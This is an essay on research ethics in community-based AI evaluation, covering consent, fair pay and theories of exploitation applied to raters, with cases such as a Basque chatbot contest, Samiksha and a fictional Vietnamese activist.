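# Respect for participants and the risk of exploitation in community-based AI evaluation and feedback work

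## Who contributes to AI evaluation and what respect for them requires

In community-based AI evaluation, members of an affected group judge an AI system's output or help decide what counts as good or harmful output. It is part of the wider field of feedback work, in which people rate, rank, correct or comment on AI outputs so that developers can measure or change a system. Some of these people are paid, some volunteer, and some do not know they are doing it. The ethical debate concerns what developers and researchers owe them, and when an arrangement becomes exploitation. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, and it can happen even when that person consents and benefits.

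*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which a university group in the Basque Country trained a set of chatbots to write Basque, each by a different method. To find out which method worked best, the group opened a test to any Basque speaker for 14 days. Participants registered, typed a request and compared the answers of two models, choosing the better one (or a tie) once for content and once for the quality of the language. About 1,680 people took part and gave 12,890 judgements, an average of just under eight each.

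Each participant gave some time and a judgement that only a Basque speaker could make. They also gave personal data, since they had to state their levels of education and Basque to register, and the team later released the requests they had typed. The researchers gained a ranking of their methods and the first public set of Basque preference data, which other developers can use to train models. They also learned that their largest model matched two leading commercial systems of the time in Basque quality. The participants gained open models in their own language and, if they had been active enough, perhaps a prize.

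Other tasks are harder on participants. In red teaming, people try to make an AI system produce harmful output so that developers can find and fix the fault, and the participants have to read whatever comes out.

### Four kinds of participant

The Basque speakers were volunteers. They answered an open call, and the prizes were a lure rather than a wage.

Paid data workers depend on the work for some of their income. In Samiksha, a test of health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, the Indian organisation Karya recruited native speakers and paid them 20 rupees per rating task. The workers also recorded voice notes to explain their ratings (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*). Whether 20 rupees is fair depends on how long a rating and its voice notes take. Conditions elsewhere can be much worse. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) describes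 annotation and content moderation as jobs that carry some psychological risk and often go to underpaid workers in insecure employment.

Organisers choose invited community members for who they are. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) recruited 19 people from five African communities (Hausa, Kikuyu, Luo, AmaXhosa and Xichangana) to judge illustrated AI-written stories about everyday life with diabetes. Each person rated 20 practice stories and then 40 more, marking the words and parts of images that seemed true to life or not. Each community also held three focus groups of about two hours. The participants put in far more time than a typical Basque volunteer did, and received an internet allowance and gift vouchers.

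The remaining contributors are people studied without being asked. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives several examples: photographers whose pictures ended up in ImageNet, a dataset that much image recognition relies on; people whose movements supply Google Maps with traffic data; and anyone who sorts photographs to get past a reCAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep out bots.

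One person can hold two of these roles in a project. Karya's raters were paid, but the researchers also wanted them as ordinary Indian chatbot users who could draw on their own experience. In the same project, five civil-society organisations advised without pay on the health topics and the criteria for a good answer. Hamna and colleagues plan to pay such organisations as the work grows.

### What community members know

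Finding 19 suitable people in five communities takes longer than posting a task on a crowdwork platform. Researchers do it because insiders notice things that general raters miss. In the study by Ochieng and colleagues, an AmaXhosa participant noticed that a story presented *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, as food. A Xichangana participant explained that people don't wear hats in hospital consultations because it is disrespectful. Another found the Portuguese fluent but Brazilian, with too many gerunds for Mozambique. Hamna and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators from outside a region were more likely to accept exaggerated or stereotyped pictures of it as representative.

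Insiders can also spot errors in the test itself. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* that an existing cultural benchmark contained a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving. Local people had contributed to that benchmark, so their involvement does not guarantee that the questions are sound. Uzor and colleagues had native speakers check every item in their own benchmark, and changed or dropped those the speakers could not agree on.

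Knowledge of harm is different, because the people harmed may be the only ones who recognise it. *DisaBench* (2026), a framework for finding disability-related harms in language models, involved five workshops with more than 100 disabled people. Its list of harms includes answers that pity the user and answers that get worse once the user mentions a disability. Red-teaming specialists on the project already knew how to make models fail, but they found that existing safety categories did not fit disability.

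Groups also disagree about the same output. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) discusses a study in which men rated responses as less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than White participants did. A developer who reduces such ratings to a majority vote may discard the views of the people most exposed to the harm.

Whether AI judges could replace human ones depends heavily on the community. Ochieng and colleagues had five AI models score the same stories. For Luo, the models' scores correlated closely with people's (0.82 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect correlation). For Xichangana, the models scored the stories 35 to 45 points too high on a 100-point scale, and the community's own average was only 24.5. In Samiksha, the correlation between AI and human ratings was about 0.13, though ordinary variation among the human raters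 may partly explain why it was so low. Newer models may well do better, but people from the community would still have to rate enough output to show it.

Still, a few insiders cannot speak for a whole people. Ochieng and colleagues acknowledge this about their 19 participants, whom they recruited through referrals, professional contacts and community networks. The oldest was 44, and the absence of older people is a real gap in a study of custom.

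### The Belmont principles

The usual vocabulary for what researchers owe the people they study comes from medicine. In 1979 a US national commission issued the Belmont Report. The commission had in mind abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor Black men with syphilis so as not to interrupt the research. The report set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

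Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. Samiksha's organisers applied this principle in a small way when they let data workers who were writing test questions skip any health topic, including reproductive health.

In research, the principle is applied mainly through informed consent, which the commission divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Ochieng and colleagues obtained written consent from all 19 participants, but written consent does not guarantee comprehension. Karya's raters became more willing to criticise the chatbots once they understood that they were evaluating the chatbots and were not being evaluated themselves. Some had presumably misunderstood this basic fact about the study until then.

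Voluntariness rules out coercion, which means getting agreement by threatening to make someone worse off. It also rules out what the Belmont Report calls undue influence, an excessive or improper offer made to win compliance. Later writing uses a closely related term, undue inducement, for an offer so attractive that it distorts a person's judgement of the risks. The Basque prizes led some users to rush through comparisons, and the team had to ban those users. But comparing two chatbot answers carries little risk for users to misjudge, so the harm was to the data.

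Consent also includes the right to withdraw at any time. A rater can always stop rating, but may not be able to take back ratings already given, because once a team has published a dataset, as the Basque group did, it no longer controls the copies. Participants therefore need to know before they start when their contribution becomes permanent. People who meet a reCAPTCHA have even less choice, because they can't reach the web page if they refuse the task.

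Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm, increase the possible benefits and limit the risks to those the research needs. The commission even told them to ask whether they need human subjects at all. Red teaming by people who are the targets of stereotypes is a hard case, because the knowledge that makes them good at it may also make the output more upsetting to read. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) points to the heavy emotional labour (managing one's own feelings in order to do a task) that earlier research found among people who evaluate harmful content. The paper calls for developers to treat such participants as "experts by experience" rather than as extra crowdworkers. By the commission's reasoning, developers should use AI judges wherever community ratings have shown them to be reliable, and ask people to evaluate only the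 rest.

Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission held that groups already carrying heavy burdens should be the last to take on risky research, unless the research directly concerns their own condition. Community-based evaluation relies on that exception, which covers disabled people looking for disability harms in the *DisaBench* workshops but would not cover a company that used the same people as a convenient pool for general safety testing. As for benefits, the Basque team released its models openly, so the speakers who did the rating can use them.

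An ethics review board (in the United States, an institutional review board) must approve research on human subjects before it starts. The commission said that any activity with an element of research should go through review. Samiksha had approval from such a board and from Karya. Whether the law treats people who rate AI output as human subjects is a separate question.

### Arnstein's ladder

A study can meet all three Belmont principles while its participants have no say in what it measures or what happens to the results. The classic account of that gap comes from urban planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, looked at US federal programmes against poverty and urban decay, which had to involve residents and mostly, in Arnstein's view, went through the motions. Arnstein ranked participation by how much power it gave people over the outcome:

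| Rung | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Citizens run the programme |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Citizens hold most of the seats where decisions fall |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Citizens negotiate with officials and strike bargains |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Citizens advise; officials decide |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials collect opinions and promise nothing |
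| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Information flows one way |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Officials set out to "cure" the participants |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Officials use committees as public relations |

Arnstein's remarks on surveys also apply to AI evaluation. One resident complained that nothing ever came of the questions, except that the surveyor earned $3 an hour and her washing did not get done. Poor mothers repeatedly said in surveys that they wanted small playgrounds, but most of them did not know what other options they had. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. A rater who chooses between answer A and answer B is in a similar position, because the rater cannot say that the clinic should have hired a nurse instead of using AI.

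On Arnstein's ladder, the Basque contest was consultation. Samiksha's civil-society advisers stood about a rung higher, because their advice shaped the criteria, though the research team decided what to keep. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification because neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and real programmes might need 150 rungs. The ladder also measures only power, so a participant's rung doesn't show whether they are well paid or exhausted.

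### Participation as work, consultation and justice

Sloane and colleagues brought this line of criticism to machine learning in 2020 with three categories of participation that account for labour as well as power. Participation as work covers everything people do that makes a system run or improve, from labelling images for pay to correcting a map by driving. They argue that much of this work happens without consent, acknowledgement or pay. Participation as consultation is a short project in which designers ask outsiders for their views and then move on. Participation as justice is a long partnership in which both sides benefit and designers work with a group instead of for it.

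They allege participation-washing, which means using the appearance of participation to make a project look legitimate when the participants had little influence. They attribute this to economics, because a technology company makes money by taking a product into new settings without a matching rise in cost, whereas real partnership has to start again in each setting. Consultation therefore tends to happen early and then decline as the product spreads. They ask developers to treat participation as work, with consent, pay and a way to opt out. They also want developers to fit each consultation to its context and to claim justice only for lasting partnerships, though they doubt a commercial product can meet that standard.

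This short position paper argues from examples, many of them from architecture and international development, and cannot show how common participation-washing is. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023) later provided some support, based on interviews with three outside experts and nine practitioners involved in public participation at commercial AI labs. The labs used participation ad hoc, with no shared standards, and the practitioners described high costs, misaligned incentives and commercial secrecy. They also believed in their work. If that is typical, much participation-washing may happen without any intent to deceive.

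### Lessons from earlier participation

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces how "participation" came to describe very different practices. In Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, it meant that workers and their unions gained some control over new technology at work. In the same decades, large US companies took up participatory design to make better office products at lower cost, and the people who helped did not have to benefit. Earlier, under the "Dual Mandate" of the 1920s, British colonial governments in Africa ruled through local chiefs and cited the chiefs' involvement as proof of legitimacy.

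Participation aimed at improving a product is still common. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, observes that it suits technology companies because it adapts something that already exists, but that it can feel extractive to participants, who get little chance to question the premise.

Birhane and colleagues disagree with Sloane and colleagues about whether people who never agreed to take part count as participants. "To participate, requires knowing that one is participating," Birhane and colleagues write, so a person whose data a company harvests is not a participant in any full sense. Sloane and colleagues count such people because their labour has value and they should get something for it. The broader usage is more practical for deciding what people are owed, as long as nobody takes "participant" to imply consent.

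Two cases from Birhane and colleagues show that a community can run a project without controlling its results. Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people from over 20 countries, built translation benchmarks for 39 African languages, with open roles and democratic votes on its agendas. That would put it near the top of Arnstein's ladder of participation. Yet Birhane and colleagues warn that companies with more computing power could take the published results and keep most of the profit. Māori speakers in New Zealand, who recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018, did not let companies take the recordings. They drew up rules of data sovereignty, a community's right to decide how others use its data. They insist that any technology made from the recordings must primarily benefit Māori people, and that Māori people should build it.

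## Philosophical arguments about when participation is exploitative

Masakhane's members worked willingly, without being threatened or lied to, and got benchmarks in their own languages. Birhane and colleagues still worry that richer companies will keep most of the profit. If such an arrangement is unfair, it must be because of its terms or its background conditions, and philosophers disagree about which.

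In a hypothetical case, a rater would accept $3 an hour to compare chatbot answers, and a developer pays $4. Each hour of ratings is worth $60 to the developer after its other costs. The rater knows what the work involves and takes it freely.

### Exploitation, coercion and undue inducement

Small changes to the case would add wrongs that are absent from the original. If the developer threatened to get the rater banned from the platform for refusing, that would be coercion. If it promised ordinary customer-service chats but sent descriptions of violence, that would be deception. If it offered $400 an hour for the violent material, and the money kept the rater from thinking about the likely nightmares, the offer would be an undue inducement.

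Berkey argues in *The Exploitation of Work*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook, that we can tell whether exploitation is a distinct wrong only from cases where the employer has not used force or deception or left workers worse off, since any of these would already explain why the employer acted wrongly. Philosophers mostly use sweatshops as their example, but Berkey warns that many real sweatshops also involve these other wrongs. The same may be true of data work.

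Exploitation requires that the exploiter gain something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) illustrates this with two complaints about medical training. Teachers who insult students are abusing them but not exploiting them, because nobody benefits. Hospitals that work interns for long hours at low pay may be exploiting them, because the hospitals or their patients benefit.

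The exploited person can also gain from the deal. A hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water is better off than without it, though most people would say the seller took unfair advantage. The rater is likewise $1 better off than with no deal, but may be worse off than with a fair one. Whether that is so depends on what the fair deal would have been. Alan Wertheimer, the philosopher whose 1996 book shaped the modern debate, called harmful and nonconsensual exploitation a "no-brainer" in lecture slides for the NIH, the US government's medical research agency. In the same slides he wrote "This is HARD" about how to tell when a deal that helps both sides is unfair.

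### Fair shares and fair prices

The simplest approach is to look at how the two sides divide the gain. The gain is $57, the difference between the $60 the work is worth to the developer and the $3 minimum the rater would accept. The rater gets $1 of it and the developer gets $56. An equal split would put the pay at $31.50.

But the desert case shows that an equal split can't be the general standard. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker gets about 99.9% of the surplus and the seller about 0.1%. By an equal-split standard, the hiker is exploiting the seller, which is absurd.

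A more technical proposal uses the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which picks the price at which the product of the two sides' gains is largest. If each extra dollar matters equally to both sides, the price is again $31.50. If the rater's benefit instead grows only with the square root of the extra money, because the first dollars buy food and later ones buy less urgent things, the price falls to $22. If each dollar matters equally but the rater has a better fallback and would refuse anything under $10, the price rises to $35. Raters in greater need are therefore paid less, which may be a good prediction of how bargaining goes but is a strange idea of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection with the example of a traveller who has to sell a phone cheaply after a burglary, since the burglary counts as part of the starting position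 in the formula.

Wertheimer instead defined the fair price as the one a hypothetical competitive market would produce, with no undue pressure and no gaps in information between the parties. Richard (2021), in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, explains the idea through one of Wertheimer's examples. Joe's car is stuck in a snowstorm, and he would pay up to 100 denarii for a tow. Jane would do it for 50 but plans to charge 100. Then Ann arrives with another truck, and competition pushes the price down to 50. So 50 is the fair price, and Jane would be exploiting Joe by charging 100 even if Ann had never arrived.

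The rater's situation might be the reverse of Joe's. Suppose only one developer is buying ratings in Kikuyu and only a few suitable people are available. A second developer who needed the same raters would bid up the pay, possibly close to $60, so $4 is unfair by Wertheimer's test. People with the right knowledge are often scarce in community-based evaluation, so a developer can't justify low pay for a Kikuyu speaker by pointing to the going rate for general crowdwork.

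The test gives a different answer when workers are plentiful. Suppose several competing developers need a total of 1,000 raters, and 10,000 people would do the work for about $4 an hour or less. Anyone who holds out for $20 loses the job to someone who will accept less. Pay settles near $4, though each rater still produces $60 an hour. No developer has special power over anyone, and the actual price is the market price.

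Wertheimer could not easily reply that poverty is itself a form of undue pressure, because the pressure he wanted to exclude comes from special vulnerabilities in one party's situation. John Locke made the same distinction in the seventeenth century. Locke thought a merchant may charge more for corn in a town close to famine, because the price there is higher for everyone, but may not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. Ten thousand poor raters are more like the hungry town than the captain. Wertheimer accepted that such a market price might not be just, all things considered, and claimed only that it might not be exploitative.

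Richard thinks that most wage exploitation happens in competitive markets, and that Wertheimer's test therefore doesn't count the cases that worry people most as exploitation. Richard argues that even when a labour market is in equilibrium, the high costs of making and changing contracts may prevent the parties from reaching an available fairer wage, so an efficient market can still be unfair. The criticism seems right for competitive markets, but Wertheimer's test is still useful where a developer is the only buyer, which is common in small languages.

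Economists in the early twentieth century defined exploitation more neatly, as paying workers less than the value the last worker hired adds to output. If a rater's last hour adds $60 and the rater is paid $4 for it, the rater is underpaid by $56. But the ten-thousandth comparison of the same two chatbots usually adds less than the hundredth, so the fair wage for identical work would fall as a team grew and rise when somebody quit.

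### Respect and the duty to the vulnerable

Other philosophers look at how the stronger party treats the weaker one. Ruth Sample, whose 2003 book is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists three ways of failing to respect another person's value in a transaction: neglecting what the person needs for their wellbeing, taking advantage of an injustice, and treating as merchandise an aspect of the person that nobody should sell. Sample later accepts that the third is not exploitation on its own. Apart from injustice, that leaves a demand that people who encounter someone with unmet basic needs respond to those needs rather than treat them as a chance to profit.

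By this standard $4 may be acceptable in one town and not in another, and the $60 matters much less than the local price of food and rent. The standard fits full-time data workers well but occasional participants badly. A Basque volunteer who makes eight comparisons in an evening can't expect them to cover a month's rent, and it would be odd to say that the organisers owe every participant a living. The encyclopedia has a similar example of a customer at an apple stand. The seller's living expenses don't determine the price of one apple, because the price needed to cover them depends on how many apples the seller sells. Needs are also irrelevant to some unfair deals, such as when one rich person cheats another over a yacht.

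Another account of disrespect is Immanuel Kant's idea of treating somebody merely as a means. Berkey's objection to it applies almost exactly to the rater's case. Suppose the developer could get away with paying $3.01 but pays $4 out of sympathy. It has shown some concern for the rater, so it isn't treating the rater merely as a means. But it could easily afford more, and most people who objected to $3.01 would still object to $4.

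Robert Goodin argued in 1987 that the wrong in exploitation is playing for advantage when it is inappropriate to do so. He held that people have a duty to protect the vulnerable, however they became vulnerable. A rater who lost a job in an ordinary recession therefore has the same claim to protection as one whose government stole the family's land. Goodin's objection clearly applies to a developer who notices that a rater has no other offers and cuts the pay from $6 to $4. It applies less clearly to a task designer who sets $4 for everyone by copying a platform's default and never thinks about who will accept.

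Benjamin Ferguson proposes that an exploiter must gain unfairly and must also believe, or be negligent in failing to believe, that the gain wrongs the other person. He argues that slightly unfair deals are very common, often without anyone knowing which side has done better, and that it makes no sense to blame everybody for them. Under this rule, a task designer who copies a default pay rate once might not be to blame, but one who keeps using it after raters have complained would be.

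### Background injustice

Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation requires an earlier injustice. An employer exploits a worker when an injustice, committed by the employer or anyone else, lets the employer gain more and the worker gain less than they otherwise would have. If colonial land seizures or a discriminatory school system left a rater with few alternatives, and a developer therefore pays $4 instead of $12, the developer exploits the rater. If wages are low only because many people have the same skill, the developer does not exploit the rater, even if it could easily pay more.

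John Roemer considered exploitation between whole groups rather than in single deals. To test for capitalist exploitation, he asked whether workers would be better off, and the other group worse off, if the workers left the economy with an equal share of its property. For data work, the question is how raters would fare if they owned an equal share of the computers, models and money. They would presumably do better than $4. Roemer also required that one group dominate the other, but admitted that he lacked a clear account of domination.

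Matt Zwolinski denies that earlier injustice is either necessary or sufficient for exploitation. A hiker who got lost through poor planning has suffered no injustice, yet a rescuer who demands everything the hiker owns still exploits the hiker. And when an arsonist burns down a house, the builder who replaces it at the normal price profits from an injustice without exploiting anyone. The hiker example is harder for Steiner's supporters to answer than the builder example. They could say that the builder charges the same price as before the fire, while the developer pays less than it would have paid in a fairer world.

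Critics of the AI industry usually use the term "exploitation" more broadly still. *Discipline and Label* (2024) objects that economics and machine-learning research habitually describe annotation as a voluntary market exchange. It argues that the spread of annotation helps to keep dispossessed people dependent on low-wage work. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, for whom exploitation is a social process that steadily transfers one group's energies to the benefit of another. They apply this to annotators and to academic researchers, who spend their effort improving scores on benchmarks that a few rich institutions promote and profit from. This transfer can happen without anyone intending it. They warn that developers may include marginalised communities mainly to raise existing scores or reach new markets, while leaving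 the communities' own standards for a good model out of the test.

That warning covers a problem that the rater's pay doesn't reveal, since a developer could pay $31.50 and still let the rater choose only between answers A and B. But such accounts make it harder to say who should do what, because a labour market can make people vulnerable but doesn't receive the $56. Branford and Kraft reply that well-funded labs have more power to change things and so carry more of the responsibility.

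These theories often imply that the same jobs are exploitative, but for different reasons. The cases below show where the theories differ by keeping the $4 fixed and changing the other facts. The middle column uses only the basic-needs part of Sample's view, which the philosopher Jeremy Snyder shares.

| Facts around the $4 wage | Competitive price (Wertheimer) | Basic needs (Sample, Snyder) | Past injustice (Steiner) |
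|---|---|---|---|
| Only one developer is hiring; $4 covers the rater's needs; no injustice affected wages | Exploitative | Not exploitative | Not exploitative |
| Many developers and many raters compete; $4 doesn't cover needs; no injustice affected wages | Not exploitative | Exploitative | Not exploitative |
| Many developers and many raters compete; $4 covers needs; past injustice lowered wages | Not exploitative | Not exploitative | Exploitative |

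Fairwork's *Theme in Focus* on varieties of exploitation in platform work says that whether platform workers are exploited depends on the definition of exploitation. In practice, a developer can avoid most of this argument by paying enough to satisfy all three columns.

### The non-worseness claim

One argument, if it works, defeats all of these accounts at once. Its central premise is the non-worseness claim, which holds that a deal can't be morally worse than no deal when both sides agree to it, both gain, nobody else suffers and neither had a duty to deal with the other. Berkey sets out the argument in steps, which run as follows for the rater:

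1. The developer does nothing wrong by not hiring the rater.
2. The rater takes the job freely and gains from it.
3. A voluntary deal that benefits both sides can't be morally worse than no deal.
4. So hiring the rater at $4 is no worse than not hiring the rater.
5. Anything no worse than a permissible act is itself permissible.
6. So the developer may hire the rater at $4.

The argument rests on the same concern for the rater that makes people uneasy about paying $4. Someone who cares about the rater should hesitate before preferring a world in which the rater loses the dollar. It also seems odd to blame the developer and not the thousands of firms that never offered the rater anything. The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks paying $4 is wrong has to reject a premise.

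People who care about fair shares reject step 3. Berkey retells a story in which one person owns an oven and ingredients and another helps bake a cake, so both have a claim to it. If the helper's fair share is a third, it remains a third even if the helper was hungry enough to agree to a tenth. The owner was free not to bake, but that freedom doesn't include a right to set whatever terms the owner likes once they bake together. Fairness theorists usually make an exception for employers who couldn't pay more and stay in business. That exception might cover a university team with a tiny grant, but not a developer that nets $56 an hour.

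Accounts based on respect have more trouble with step 3. They need to show that paying someone $4 is more disrespectful than ignoring them, but ignoring a person in need also seems disrespectful.

Other philosophers, including Berkey, reject the reasoning behind step 1. The developer has no duty to hire this particular rater, since others are just as poor. But it may have a duty to do something for the whole group of people who would accept such terms, and it fails in that duty by paying as little as it can. Berkey reports Joe Horton's reply to the objection that this is too demanding: the developer could give up its entire gain from the deal and be no worse off than if it had hired nobody. In Berkey's own, less demanding example, a sweatshop owner who could make $200,000 a year must pass on half of it. Halving the developer's $56 in the same way would raise the rater's pay to $32, though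 the theory does not specify half. On this view, the developer also wrongs the applicants it turns away, whose availability helps keep pay low.

Step 1 is weaker still in community-based evaluation. A company that sells a health chatbot to Kannada speakers arguably ought to have Kannada speakers test it, in which case hiring no testers would be wrong. The condition that nobody else suffers also often fails, because ratings from a few people shape how a system treats or portrays everyone in their community, including those who never agreed to take part and weren't paid.

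Wertheimer's position seems to have changed. According to Richard, Wertheimer rejected the non-worseness claim in 1996 because he compared an unfair deal with a fair one rather than with no deal. By that measure, an exploitative marriage is worse than Jane's overpriced tow because it falls further short of what would be fair. Wertheimer's later book on clinical research is much more sympathetic to the claim. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Rethinking the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Wertheimer doubts in the book that any sound argument shows that a consensual, mutually beneficial deal is morally worse than refusing to deal.

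The argument's warning about remedies does still apply. Wertheimer separated how wrong a deal is from whether outsiders should stop it. Richard describes a middle position, which the philosopher David Faraci calls the "reasonable view": the employer does exploit the worker, but outsiders shouldn't interfere in ways that might make the job disappear. A rule requiring $15 an hour would leave the invented developer with a gain of $45, so the developer would probably keep hiring. The same rule would end a job in which an hour of ratings was worth $10. Developers also have less to redistribute where competition has already forced them to pass the savings on to customers. Someone who objects to $4 should therefore usually ask for better pay rather than an end to the work.

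### The payment dilemma

Low pay can be criticized as exploitation and high pay as undue inducement, so it can seem that no amount is safe. Medical researchers have long debated this problem. Phillips (2011), in *Exploitation in payments to research subjects*, argues that when people take part in research to earn money, fairness requires a fair wage, so payment should have a lower limit.

The worry about undue inducement is that money will blind people to risks they ought to refuse. Comparing two harmless chatbot answers carries almost no risk, so a rater who eagerly accepts $31.50 an hour has made no mistake, and the developer can't justify paying $4 by citing undue inducement. If the job were to read hundreds of hateful messages about the rater's own ethnic group, the developer would first have to decide whether the risk was acceptable. If it is, people may reasonably take it for high pay.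 If it isn't, low pay protects nobody, because the people who most need the money will still accept and bear the same risk for less.

This reply mostly succeeds, but a review board can only judge a risk for people in general. A task that most participants can tolerate may be very bad for someone with a history of abuse, and a large payment gives that person a reason to hide it. A developer can address this without cutting pay, for example by letting participants skip topics, as Samiksha's organisers did, or stop early and keep the full fee.

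Even when overpayment is no longer a worry, organisers still have to decide how much pay is fair. The organisers of the participatory annotation workshops in *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) considered basing pay on the number of articles each person annotated or the hours they spent. They doubted that either would be fair, because the same work takes some participants much more time or emotional effort than others. They also struggled with the fact that the same sum is worth far more in some places than in others. Ubuntu, an African ethic in which people are understood through their relationships, suggests a different account of compensation.

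### Epistemic exploitation

The arguments above treat the rater as someone selling time, but members of marginalised groups are often asked for something more personal, an explanation of how they are mistreated. *Epistemic Exploitation* (Berenstain, 2016) uses its title as the name for cases in which privileged people compel marginalised people to educate them about the oppression they face. This work is typically unpaid, unrecognised and emotionally tiring.

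Coercion here usually means social pressure. In one of Berenstain's examples, a white stranger touches the hair of Amina, a Black woman, who tells her to stop. Amina's white acquaintance Ben asks why she was so rude. Amina is tired and doesn't want to explain. But if she refuses, Ben may see her as an angry Black woman, and if she explains, she does work she never agreed to. Berenstain calls this a double bind. Even if Amina explains, Ben can respond with doubts, and she would have to answer each one with another explanation. Berenstain considers the demand exploitative because it takes time and energy that Amina could have spent on something else, even when the listener learns something and changes.

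Not every community evaluation fits this description. Telling a developer that *umxhentso* is a dance and not a food does not require describing oppression. Asking disabled people to explain to a red team why a pitying answer is harmful comes much closer to fitting.

Paying participants solves only part of the problem. Payment removes one of the four features and may help with another, since paid work is easier to recognise as work. It also makes up for some of the lost time, but it doesn't make a participant free to refuse. A disabled employee whose manager asks for help with a disability test may worry about looking uncooperative, however large the bonus. Someone who answers a public advertisement they could have ignored without consequences is much freer to refuse. Berenstain says in a footnote that marginalised people can genuinely choose to teach others about their oppression, as long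 as they aren't doing it because they fear the consequences of refusing.

An essay in Philosophie InDebate, which focuses on trans people, uses the term "epistemic extortion" for situations in which an institution will carry out a project that affects a community whether or not the community helps. For example, a trans person who expects a company to release a chatbot next month, whether or not it is ready, might take part only to limit the damage, and would have no good way to refuse even if the fee were generous.

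Paid participants can also face default doubt. If a developer pays disabled raters, asks them to prove that an answer is harmful and then lets a majority of non-disabled raters overrule them, it has paid for their explanations and ignored them. Payment is therefore necessary in most cases but never enough by itself. Berenstain also points out that people often demand knowledge that already exists and that they haven't bothered to look for. This suggests that developers should first read what disabled people have already written about pity and condescension, and then pay them to judge what can't be learned from those writings, such as how a new model behaves.

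### The case of Thuy

Even if a company pays well, asks politely and accepts a refusal, the community might get very little from the improved system. The short workshop paper *Provocation: Who benefits from "inclusion" in Generative AI?* (Dalal, Hall and Johnson, 2024) uses an invented story to test the common promise that communities will be better off because AI systems depict them better.

Thuy is a cultural preservation activist in Vietnam. A technology company invites her and other Vietnamese advocates to label photographs of cultural artefacts, which it will use to train and evaluate a system that makes images from text. Thuy is excited because she wants the world to see Vietnam accurately. The company pays her once and hasn't considered giving participants any ownership or control over the data or the model. Dalal and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the labels improve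 the system, though they note that researchers don't yet know how to reliably turn community feedback into better depictions.

The company earns from the improved system for years, while Thuy is paid once. The company may also charge for access, in which case Thuy's neighbours would have to pay for a model that it couldn't have improved without people like her. Some of them have unreliable internet connections, and others may find the interface hard to use.

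People who never use the system could also benefit if others used it well, for example if a marketing firm made an accurate advertisement that millions of people saw. But Thuy has no say in what marketing firms do. Dalal and colleagues also cite media scholars who find that better representation doesn't improve a group's material circumstances unless political and economic conditions are also right.

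Better depictions also create new risks. A textbook publisher that can generate convincing Vietnamese scenes may stop consulting and paying Vietnamese people. Others can use the same ability for impersonation, misinformation or violent and sexual images. Thuy's community has to rely on the company to prevent this, and strict limits on use may cost the company money.

Dalal and colleagues conclude that developers should tell participants plainly which benefits they can expect and what those benefits depend on. They acknowledge that their story is speculative and its characters are imaginary, though they drew it from their own experience as AI researchers. They also acknowledge that the barriers will differ between communities. They don't object to involving marginalised groups or want existing projects to stop.

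The case shows that a better model doesn't automatically make a community better off, but it doesn't show how often the benefits fail to arrive. Benefits can also arrive by either of the two routes, so a schoolbook can use a better picture even if a paywall shuts out Thuy's neighbours. Some barriers are a company's choice. The Basque team released its models openly, which removes the paywall but not the problem of poor internet connections.

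The story doesn't give enough support for the complaint about the single payment. A carpenter who builds a shop gets paid once, and few people think the shopkeeper owes the carpenter a share of the takings. The best argument that the company would owe Thuy more, even if it had paid a fair price for her hours, is that she supplied more than her hours. She also contributed knowledge that her community built up over generations, and she can't sign away the interests of everyone who will live with the results. Shared ownership is one proposed remedy.

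There is still a good case for taking part. The company will probably release an image generator whether or not Thuy helps, and without her the generator may keep producing fake temples and the wrong clothes. Those pictures will affect Vietnamese people even if they never pay for the product. Thuy also has her own reasons to help, and it would be condescending to tell an activist not to spend her time on what she cares about most. Evaluation can reveal faults before release, which training data alone can't do. But the likely release also puts pressure on Thuy to help, which is a reason to doubt how free her choice is.

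Participants may also have more bargaining power than they realise. In an appendix, Dalal and colleagues discuss "data leverage", contributors' power to withhold or redirect their data. They suggest estimating fair pay from how much a developer would spend to keep contributors from using that power. One rater who walks away from the $4 job costs the developer little if a replacement is waiting. If all the suitable raters walked away together, the developer would be better off paying anything up to $60 an hour than losing their work.

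Dalal and colleagues also want participants to be able to decide that a project shouldn't go ahead. For example, a group of queer scholars noticed that voice-cloning systems performed worse on gay speakers' voices and considered building a better one. They decided against it because others could use an accurate clone to mock or monitor gay people. Asking participants only which of two clones sounds better would not have elicited that objection.

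### Premises that need facts

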